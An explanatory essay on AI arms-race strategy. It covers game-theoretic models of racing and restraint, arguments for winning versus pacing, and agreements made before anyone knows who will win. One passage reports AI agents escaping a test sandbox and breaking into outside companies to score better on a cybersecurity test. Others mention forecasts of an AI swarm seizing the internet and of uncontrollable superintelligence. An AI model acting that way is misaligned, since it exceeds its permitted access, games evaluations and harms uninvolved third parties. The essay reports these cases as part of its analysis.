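# Racing or restraint when nobody knows who will win: arms-race reasoning about AI

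## What kind of race this is, and what the competitors do not know

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Each gains by finishing first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. At the end of 2026 the main competitors are a few American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, their Chinese counterparts, and the governments of the United States and China. Some of the companies say they would slow down if the others did. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026 that the company expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But Presidents Donald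 Trump and Xi Jinping had both rejected a slowdown, Forlini (2026) reported in September in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a remark that jacquesthibs (2026) discusses in *Trump on superintelligence*, but these do not yet limit how fast anyone may develop AI. None of the competitors can see everything that the others have.

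### Piling up weapons, or racing to a new technology

The phrase "arms race" covers two different situations. In one, a build-up, the weapon already exists and both sides know how to make it. Each adds to its stock because the other does. There is no finish line, and a side that falls behind this year can build more next year. The main danger is that the two sides may one day use the weapons against each other.

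In a race to a technology that nobody has yet, there is a finish line, or at least the competitors believe there is, and they gain speed by giving up safety. In AI the trade is quite direct. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced a compulsory test of alignment (whether a system does what its makers intend) before staff could use the model widely, as Lehane describes. Such a test takes time, so a company that skips it reaches the next step sooner. Restraint means going slower or more safely than one could. It can be a moratorium, which is an agreed halt until stated conditions are met, or pacing, which slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm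 that they have, while training goes on.

The other difference is that carelessness in such a race can hurt people who had no part in it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the cloud firm Modal Labs. They did it to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast from the head of a competing company, but the July incident already harmed companies that did not choose OpenAI's precautions. In this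 kind of race, a disaster is an outcome of careless development that harms every competitor, including the one that caused it.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons often blur the difference between a race to get a technology first and a build-up of weapons both sides already have. Forlini notes that Amodei has likened the rivalry with China to the Cold War, but for most of the Cold War both sides had the bomb and were adding to their arsenals. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the first atomic bomb, is a closer comparison. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, used it when he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A build-up is easier to limit by treaty, because inspectors can count warheads and a cap leaves each side with a deterrent. When a technology does not exist yet, inspectors have nothing to count, and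 whoever gets it first may no longer see a reason to sign. AI is partly a build-up too, since states can stockpile computing chips and deny them to one another, as the United States does when it limits exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### Three kinds of ignorance

People who call the race uncertain may mean that nobody knows who is ahead, how much a competitor's effort raises its chance of winning, or whether anyone can reach the goal. These meanings are easy to confuse.

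Someone is ahead in the AI race, but the competitors may not know who, partly because companies often hold stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and five days later revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A rival that judged OpenAI by Astra would have underrated it. Favaro and Clark add that developers can hide a training run, the long computation that produces a model, far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Some people are confident anyway. Trump told reporters on September 26 that "we're leading China by a lot", in remarks quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). That same month Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor, told Fortune that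 the gap was shrinking and that Amodei's proposals were an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead. Both could be right, since a large lead can shrink.

Even if spending more money and taking fewer precautions produces a lead, the lead may not produce a victory. Decisiveness is how surely a small lead in performance turns into winning. Trump assumes high decisiveness in his slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins!" So does Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Anthropic gives some reasons for doubt. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. When AI began to write more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck. Delays are longer outside the laboratory, because no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of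 use before those decades have passed. If bottlenecks like these persist, a three-month lead may matter little. But if AI systems come to design their own successors, at a pace limited only by computing power and the efficiency of their methods, a small lead could widen quickly. Favaro and Clark consider that future plausible and admit that they lack good intuitions about it.

Several of the competitors are aiming for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Progress could stall before anyone gets there. Favaro and Clark write that today's steep curves may flatten, that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or that chips and energy may run short. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same rising curve.

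A less familiar possibility is that someone builds a superintelligence and cannot control it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Competitors racing toward an impossible technology would waste their money, but if someone built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the winner would suffer the same fate as the losers and gain nothing by coming first.

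Spies or inspectors could tell a government how its rival's models compare with its own. They could not tell it how much a lead matters, because no race of this kind has finished, or whether its own scientists will be able to control what they build. So even good evidence that a government is ahead does not show that it will win.

### Three games

The fact that competitors are hurrying does not show that hurrying is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a room full of chess champions. However hard they play, they are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Grace wants to know what the prizes are for before anyone uses the race to justify risks to other people.

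Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent the prizes as numbers. In this example, two competitors, A and B, each choose restraint or racing without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below rank the four possible results for each competitor from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. A cell is therefore an equilibrium if A would do no better in the other row and B would do no better in the other column.

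In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result is to race while the other side holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restrained. A promise to restrain is not enough, because each gains by breaking it. They also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty large enough to make racing alone worse than keeping the agreement.

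The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, differs only in that each side prefers joint restraint even to racing alone. This could be the case when racing carries a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin the racer too.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The trust dilemma has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If we treat the rankings as amounts, and q is the probability A assigns to B restraining, then restraint is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore better when q is above one half. Other amounts would move that threshold but not remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2q for restraint and 2 + 2q for racing, so racing is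 better by 1 at every value of q, even when A is certain that B has stopped. Two rivals in a trust dilemma can thus fall into a race that neither wants, only because neither is sure enough of the other. Good evidence of restraint could get them out of it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that evidence would change nothing by itself.

There is also a game with nothing to negotiate. Political scientists call it deadlock.

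| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if the other stopped. But here each side also prefers both racing to both holding back. Competitors might well have these preferences if they expect great benefits from the technology and see little danger in it.

Press coverage tends to assume the first of these tables, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true in a trust dilemma. The two games differ in what a competitor would do if it were certain that the others had stopped, and *When AI builds itself* has evidence for each. Anthropic expects that it would stop too, as a player in a trust dilemma would. Yet Favaro and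 Clark also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. The company's stated intention is weak evidence, because a firm that meant to cheat would also want its rivals to believe it would stop if they did. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

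The American government has also described more than one game. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," which leaves room for a pause if China did stop. Trump's remarks less than three weeks later leave hardly any. He compared the fears about AI to hoaxes and said that a country in the lead should not open up its work to the other side, which sounds like deadlock, at least for the United States.

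Rivals may rank the outcomes differently. If A has the preferences of deadlock and B has those of the trust dilemma, A races whatever B does, and B's best reply is to race too. One side's belief that there is little to fear is then enough to cause a race, even if the other would much rather stop. A higher chance of disaster makes racing alone less attractive and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Formal models of races try to calculate the point at which this happens. Since nobody knows how likely a disaster is, the competitors cannot be sure which game they are in.

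### Three views of what to do

One response, more or less Bessent's, is to try to win, on the grounds that the rival will not stop and its victory would be intolerable. A second is to agree on restraint before anyone knows who will win, while every competitor can still imagine losing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a step toward such an agreement in July 2026, when they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). A third is to doubt that the prize is worth racing for. Grace pictures rival cities that each haul a wooden horse through their gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

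Some people combine these views. Amodei wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a speed limit and also wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Not knowing who is ahead or who will win may change how carefully rivals race, because a competitor's willingness to cut corners depends on where it thinks it stands. It may also change what they would sign, because a rule that binds the winner looks different to a party that does not know whether it will win.

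## The case for trying to win

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race agree that the technology could be catastrophic. They think that someone will build it whatever Americans do, that a rival who built it first could dominate everyone else, and that no government could check whether the others had stopped. They conclude that a government unsure whether it is ahead should hurry, because it may not get a second chance if it has overestimated its lead.

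Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Amodei defended much of the same position in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, eight months before he endorsed pacing.

### Why not knowing becomes a reason to hurry

The argument begins with the claim that nobody can stop the technology. Amodei wrote in January that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. If one company refused to build it, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop when the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce a halt.

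The point about companies is easy to believe, since several of them are close together in the race. The point about China is a political forecast, and no government had tested it by making China a serious offer. Amodei's plan also gives some reason to doubt that forecast. He wanted to slow China by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. If control of the chip supply is strong enough to do that, it might also help enforce an agreement.

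Another argument for trying to win is the danger of losing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much. Amodei likewise wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a few months after his January essay, that a country three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

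But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The comparison holds for China or the United States only if AI can neutralise those too. Aschenbrenner believes it can, for example with swarms of tiny drones that find and sabotage submarines and missile launchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an edge a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing tend to choose milder words. Amodei, for instance, has written of "robust military superiority". The United States already has something like that over most countries, but it has not been able to dictate to Russia or China.

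Both men also fear what a dictator would do with the technology at home. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. A regime that replaced them with obedient robots might never fall. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic of Amodei objects that this is mainly a danger to the Chinese people, and that other countries should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. This objection matters to Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on high enmity, meaning that a rival's safe victory is much worse for a competitor than its own. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and most of the record he cites concerns repression inside China. His best evidence about the party's conduct abroad is its aim of taking Taiwan.

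Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the danger seriously only when they see how powerful AI is becoming, and by then they will also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat would have gained little by secretly building more. A government that secretly raced to superintelligence might gain everything. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the reward for racing alone is so large that it would tempt even a government that had signed in good faith. But if a few months' lead does not settle the contest, a cheat gains less and a treaty has a better chance.

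The last step in the argument is that a government should race even if it does not know whether it is ahead or behind, because it must either protect its lead or catch up. Aschenbrenner advised Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort even though he thought in 2024 that China had not yet recognized the technology's importance. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the same reasoning on both sides in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave China further behind.

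People who hold this view also think it is worse to slow down when a rival is close than to race when it is not. Slowing down could lose a country its independence, while racing unnecessarily exposes it to needless risks. So when they are unsure how close the rival is, they favor speed.

### How the US government puts it

American policy has used the language of winning since the start of Trump's second term. His Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. The Department of War (2026) quotes that sentence at the start of its AI strategy. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

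Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the strategy in a memo to senior commanders on January 9, 2026. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". In a passage that Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, he told commanders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He was writing about the armed forces' use of AI. A targeting system that sometimes misbehaves is less dangerous than a superintelligence that nobody controls, and the memo does not show that he would accept the risk of such a superintelligence.

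Trump has gone further. On a visit to Ireland in September 2026, he said that winning would help to address the risks of AI, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said there could be some guardrails but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reports that Trump's allies also consider the companies' fears overblown or self-serving.

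Trump and Aschenbrenner both recommend racing, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner wants a lead because he thinks the technology is extremely dangerous and that only a country with time to spare can handle it carefully. Trump wants a lead but doubts the danger. They would act alike while the race is close, but they might use a large lead very differently.

A country trying to win can still cooperate with its rivals in some ways. Zhang and Du argue that the United States could work with China to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. They argue that this would not require the United States to slow down, share its best models or trust the Chinese government. Such cooperation would limit some of the damage from a race, but it would not slow the race.

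### Speed as a cure for uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed on grounds that do not depend on anyone winning. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. She defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own in many fields. She thinks the long period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend.

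She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, and the neighbour arms too. Each may come to think it safer to strike now than to face a stronger enemy later. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the problem worse, since code and data are much harder to observe than missiles. Faster development would leave less time for such misjudgements. Once AGI existed, governments could also avoid some crises by using it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

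Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies can see roughly how far the others have got from published test results, computing power and disclosures about their models. A fast race in secret would keep the ambiguity and leave less time to correct mistakes. Her argument therefore gives little support to Trump, who wants speed but refuses to open up American work to China. She concedes that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses while its rival hides puts itself at a disadvantage. She hopes rivals will disclose a little at a time.

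Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the hurry itself is the danger. He points out that leading AI companies had come to give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better safety processes explain some of the change, but not all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. If competition makes companies less careful, it may also make them less open, and then Kreps would get the speed but not the visibility.

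Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the period of ambiguity very long. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026, including the AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem, fits his timetable better than hers. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, speeding up shortens it only a little and leaves less time for safety work.

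### A lead to spend on safety

A narrow victory would give the winner no time for precautions, so the more careful version of the case is to build a wide lead and then use up part of it, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" the lead. He thinks developers may have to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment research. A country two years ahead could delay for six months and still lead by eighteen, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would almost certainly not stop.

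Amodei's January plan was to create the lead by denying chips to China. This would give the democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought the buffer could last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. Meanwhile, laws and industry standards would restrain companies inside the democracies from racing one another.

The plan is attractive because it doesn't require the leader to trust its rival. The leader slows down unilaterally, for its own safety, and stays ahead. But this works only if the leader really is ahead, knows roughly by how much, and is willing to give up some of its lead.

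Theft could quickly erase a lead. Aschenbrenner warned that China could easily steal key methods from American laboratories, or even a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He expected the American government to respond by securing the laboratories and tightening its control of the technology. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the 2024 forecasts with later events and finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Export controls, for example, became looser. The United States has not consistently been willing to make the sacrifices needed to build a lead, and Amodei complained in January that its policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures such as export controls because there was so much money to be made.

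Even if the lead is real, the leader can misjudge its size. A leader that pauses for six months because it thinks it is two years ahead will lose the race if it is only two months ahead. The opposite error is to have a two-year lead but not pause at all, for fear that the lead is only two months. Aschenbrenner's own advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort makes this second error more likely, because a government that always assumes the worst about its rival will never conclude that it has time to pause.

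This also weakens the argument that ignorance is a reason to hurry, which assumed that racing was right whether a country was ahead or behind. If a country that is far ahead ought to slow down, a government has to find out whether it is far ahead. It can still race without knowing, because it fears slowing down by mistake more than racing by mistake.

As for willingness, Trump believes that the United States has a large lead, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's plan. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* reports that he accused those who want to slow down of trying to stop American progress, and said he meant to keep the lead. A president who took the danger more seriously might choose differently. Even then, a national lead does not give a company time to spare if another American company is close behind. Amodei's plan therefore needs binding rules at home, and Garekar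 describes Congress as divided and says it has not acted.

### What rivals might do if they expect to lose

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He reasons that China's leaders would have to negotiate because they would know they could not win.

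They could also attack before the winner is too strong. Aschenbrenner writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" and expects rivals to consider disabling each other's data centres before someone gains a permanent lead. His offer is partly meant to prevent such attacks. But he would make it when an American victory becomes clear, which is also when China would have the most reason to strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, adds that leaders may attack even if they are wrong to believe that a rival is about to be able to disarm them. Some strategists would even use the threat of sabotage to deter racing.

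In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could calm its rivals by promising not to destroy them. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other states, even with AI that would make it easy, rather than slower development. They find that the promise is hardest to make when everyone is certain that the United States will win.

A simple game in their appendix shows why. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and State B cannot tell whether A is aggressive. A first promises not to use its advantage against B and accepts a penalty, m, for breaking its word. B then either attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses c. If B waits and A breaks the promise, B loses V, which is larger than c, while an aggressive A gains D and incurs the penalty, for a net payoff of D − m. If B waits and A keeps the promise, both get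 zero.

An aggressive A will keep its word only if the penalty m is at least as large as D. A smaller penalty does not reassure B, because A could promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then accept the penalty. B also learns little from A's promise, because without one A faces a war that costs it c, so even the most aggressive state has a reason to promise. The exception is when an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, but then the penalty has to be larger still. Paying a large sum in advance does not help either, because an aggressive state would also pay it and recover the money through conquest.

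It is hard to find a penalty large enough to stop the winner from breaking its promises. Countries usually keep promises partly because others can punish them later, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care about punishment. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Forfeiting a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The people who made the promise may have left office by then, or power may have changed them.

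Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could take more control over first strikes. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today. Some of the milder measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close.

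The problem is easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. In the game, B should attack if the chance that A will destroy it, multiplied by V, is greater than c. If V is 100 and c is 20, to use invented numbers, B should attack when it thinks the chance is above 20 percent. If B is certain that A will have the power to destroy it, A must convince B that the chance A would use that power is below 20 percent. If B thinks A has only an even chance of ever getting the power, A only has to convince B that the chance A would use it is below 40 percent. If B expects to catch up later, the promise only has to last until then.

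In Patell and Guest's result, uncertainty helps to keep the peace, whereas Kreps sees it as the main danger. The difference lies in how governments respond to it. Patell and Guest's result depends on rivals that weigh the possibilities and may decide that an attack is not worthwhile. Jervis's security dilemma describes governments that assume the worst whenever they are uncertain, so uncertainty does not reassure them.

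### What would have to be true

How much danger a country should accept in order to win depends heavily on its enmity toward its rival. Suppose it values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If p is its chance of winning and d is the chance of a disaster, its expected payoff is (1 − d) × (1 − e(1 − p)). Now suppose that without racing it has a 50 percent chance of winning and faces a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that racing would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent.

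If e is 1, meaning the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the country's prospects are worth 0.45 without racing. Racing is then better if the chance of disaster is below about 36 percent. If e is 0.2, the limit is about 14 percent. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be. In one model of a race, the decision doesn't even depend on how bad a disaster would be.

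The calculation assumes that the rival does not speed up in response. Suppose racing raises the chance of disaster to 30 percent. With e at 1, racing alone is worth 0.49, more than 0.45. If the rival then races too and the odds of winning return to even, the value falls to 0.35, even if the danger grows no further. So the case for trying to win holds only if one side can pull ahead and stay ahead, or if there is proof that the rival would have raced anyway.

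Coming first would also have to give the winner lasting power over states with nuclear weapons. James Fearon doubts this in his chapter on nuclear deterrence in the RAND collection. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a rival's victory is less frightening and there is less reason to take risks to prevent it.

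Finally, the leader would have to recognise its lead, slow down in time, and persuade the losers not to attack. Patell and Guest note that rivals would need to know the United States had no secret AI systems capable of destroying them to be fully reassured. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals would fail because a secret programme would be too tempting. After an American victory, China would have to trust that the United States had no such programme, even though China could no longer threaten it in return.

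## The case for agreeing before anyone knows who will win

If the United States and China agreed on what the winner may do before either knew who would win, each would have less to fear from the other's victory. Either could lose, so both would want rules that protect the loser. Aschenbrenner sees uncertainty about who is ahead as a reason to hurry, while people who favour an early agreement see it as a reason to negotiate. They want talks to start soon because a government that learns it is winning may lose interest.

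### Choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour

The argument comes from economics. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked how people with opposed interests could all agree to one constitution. They answered that people can predict how a single decision will affect them much better than how a general rule will. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in milk price supports because it would cost him money. He might still accept a rule that stops the government from interfering with any price, because he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose by it overall.

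Brennan and Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty, where parties choose rules before they know who will gain from them. Behind this veil, even selfish people look for rules they could live with in any position, and try above all to avoid ruin. Suppose a rule picked one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone would have the same chance of becoming the dictator, but almost everyone would reject the rule because they could lose far more than they could expect to gain. A race for a decisive advantage is a similar lottery, though the odds of winning are better with only two players.

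The political scientist Oran Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), used the idea to help explain why governments succeed in setting up joint institutions for some cross-border problems but fail for others that look similar. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he wrote that the veil can come from anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time. Negotiators know which country they represent and only need to be unsure whether the rule will help or hurt it.

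In Brennan and Buchanan's account, a rule's effects are harder to predict if it covers many cases and lasts a long time. A party that suffers under a balanced-budget rule this year may benefit from it after the next election. A race to superintelligence might happen only once. If a small lead is enough to win it permanently, the veil is only uncertainty about who will finish first, and it disappears when a clear leader emerges. If the lead keeps changing hands and no one wins permanently, a rule about AI is more like a budget rule, and rivals should find it easier to accept.

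*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) applied the argument to AI. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or when or where, and most people would prefer a guaranteed moderate gain to a small chance of an enormous one. They should therefore want something like insurance, which would redistribute part of the winner's gains. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

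Sharing might also cost the winner very little. If AI made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year. That growth is an assumption, but the arithmetic shows why people who expect a great deal from AI often think the gains would be easy to divide.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places are less likely than others to produce superintelligence. Most countries have no leading AI company and already know that they will not win. They would gladly sign an agreement to share the gains, but they have little to offer in return. Bostrom and colleagues therefore appeal to fairness, arguing that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so she should get some of the benefit. This would not persuade a government that cares only about its own prospects, though the insurance argument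 could.

### A real veil can lift

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. To test whether principles of justice are fair, he imagined free and equal people choosing them without any knowledge of their own characteristics or circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, treats this as a special case of a broader method, which curbs self-interest by leaving people unsure who will gain from their decision.

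Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* that nobody actually agreed to anything behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. He pointed out that a real contract is a reason to hold people to its terms even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed, but an imaginary contract is not. If the United States and China signed a treaty while both were unsure who would win the AI race, the eventual winner could not fairly complain that it had guessed wrong. But it could still break the treaty, which the people in Rawls's thought experiment have no opportunity to do.

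Real parties may also be less uncertain about their prospects than they seem. In *Magna Carta Club*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues against Buchanan that most constitutional rules permanently lock in advantages that some people already have. A leader's proposal to slow down invites the same suspicion that it would lock in an existing advantage, and Babic voiced that suspicion about Amodei's proposal. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* is friendlier to Brennan and Buchanan. It accepts that uncertainty makes agreement easier, but leaves open whether it does so enough for everyone to agree. An agreement between two governments would need only those two to consent, though either could refuse.

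Starting early also has a drawback. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he thought rivals should begin to collaborate before they knew who would benefit more, but expected this to be hard because few people would yet see the project as important. He suggested starting with the principle that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. By 2026 the US and Chinese governments no longer needed persuading that AI mattered, but each also had firmer opinions about who was ahead.

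### What an agreement is worth to each side

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on those opinions. Two rivals, A and B, each value their own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is 0.8, so a safe win by one is worth 0.2 to the other. A race carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. An agreement to take more precautions would cut the risk to 5 percent and give each side an equal chance of winning.

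If the odds in a race are even, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.48, to each side. The agreement is worth 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, so both should sign. A side that puts its own chance of winning at p values racing at 0.16 + 0.64p. This exceeds 0.57 when p is above about 64 percent, so a side more confident than that refuses equal terms.

A side may still accept an unequal split of the prize. If an agreement gives it a share s, the agreement is worth 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8s) to that side. The smallest share it would accept is the one that makes this value equal to the value of racing.

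| Own estimate of winning a race | Value of racing | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 64% | 0.57 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 55% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 72% |

Now suppose both sides learn that A has a 90 percent chance of winning. A would refuse an equal split but accept about 72 percent. B's remaining 28 percent is worth about 0.40 to it, compared with 0.22 from racing. A bargain is therefore still possible when both sides know the odds, and any share for A between 72 and 96 percent would leave both better off than a race. The range is just as wide at even odds, from 38 to 62 percent.

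Terms are easier to settle when neither side knows who leads, because an equal split is an obvious choice and lies in the middle of the range both would accept. Once A is known to lead, A will reject an equal split, and no other figure stands out. A will ask for 96 percent and B will offer 72, and the race may end before they agree.

In the example, a share of the winner's gains is worth the same as an equivalent chance of winning all of them. If Bostrom and colleagues are right that most people would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all of it, the example understates the value of dividing the gains.

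Agreement is harder when the two sides disagree about the odds. If A and B both put their own chance at 70 percent, each demands at least 55 percent of the prize, and no division can satisfy both. This is called mutual optimism, meaning that rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. Here a bargain is still possible up to a total of about 128 percent, when each side puts its chance at 64 percent and insists on exactly half. Neither side has to be lying. Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that different countries, and even different officials in one government, interpret the same uncertainty in different ways. Uncertainty about who will win therefore doesn't imply that the actual rivals think the odds are even, and we would need evidence to know how confident they are.

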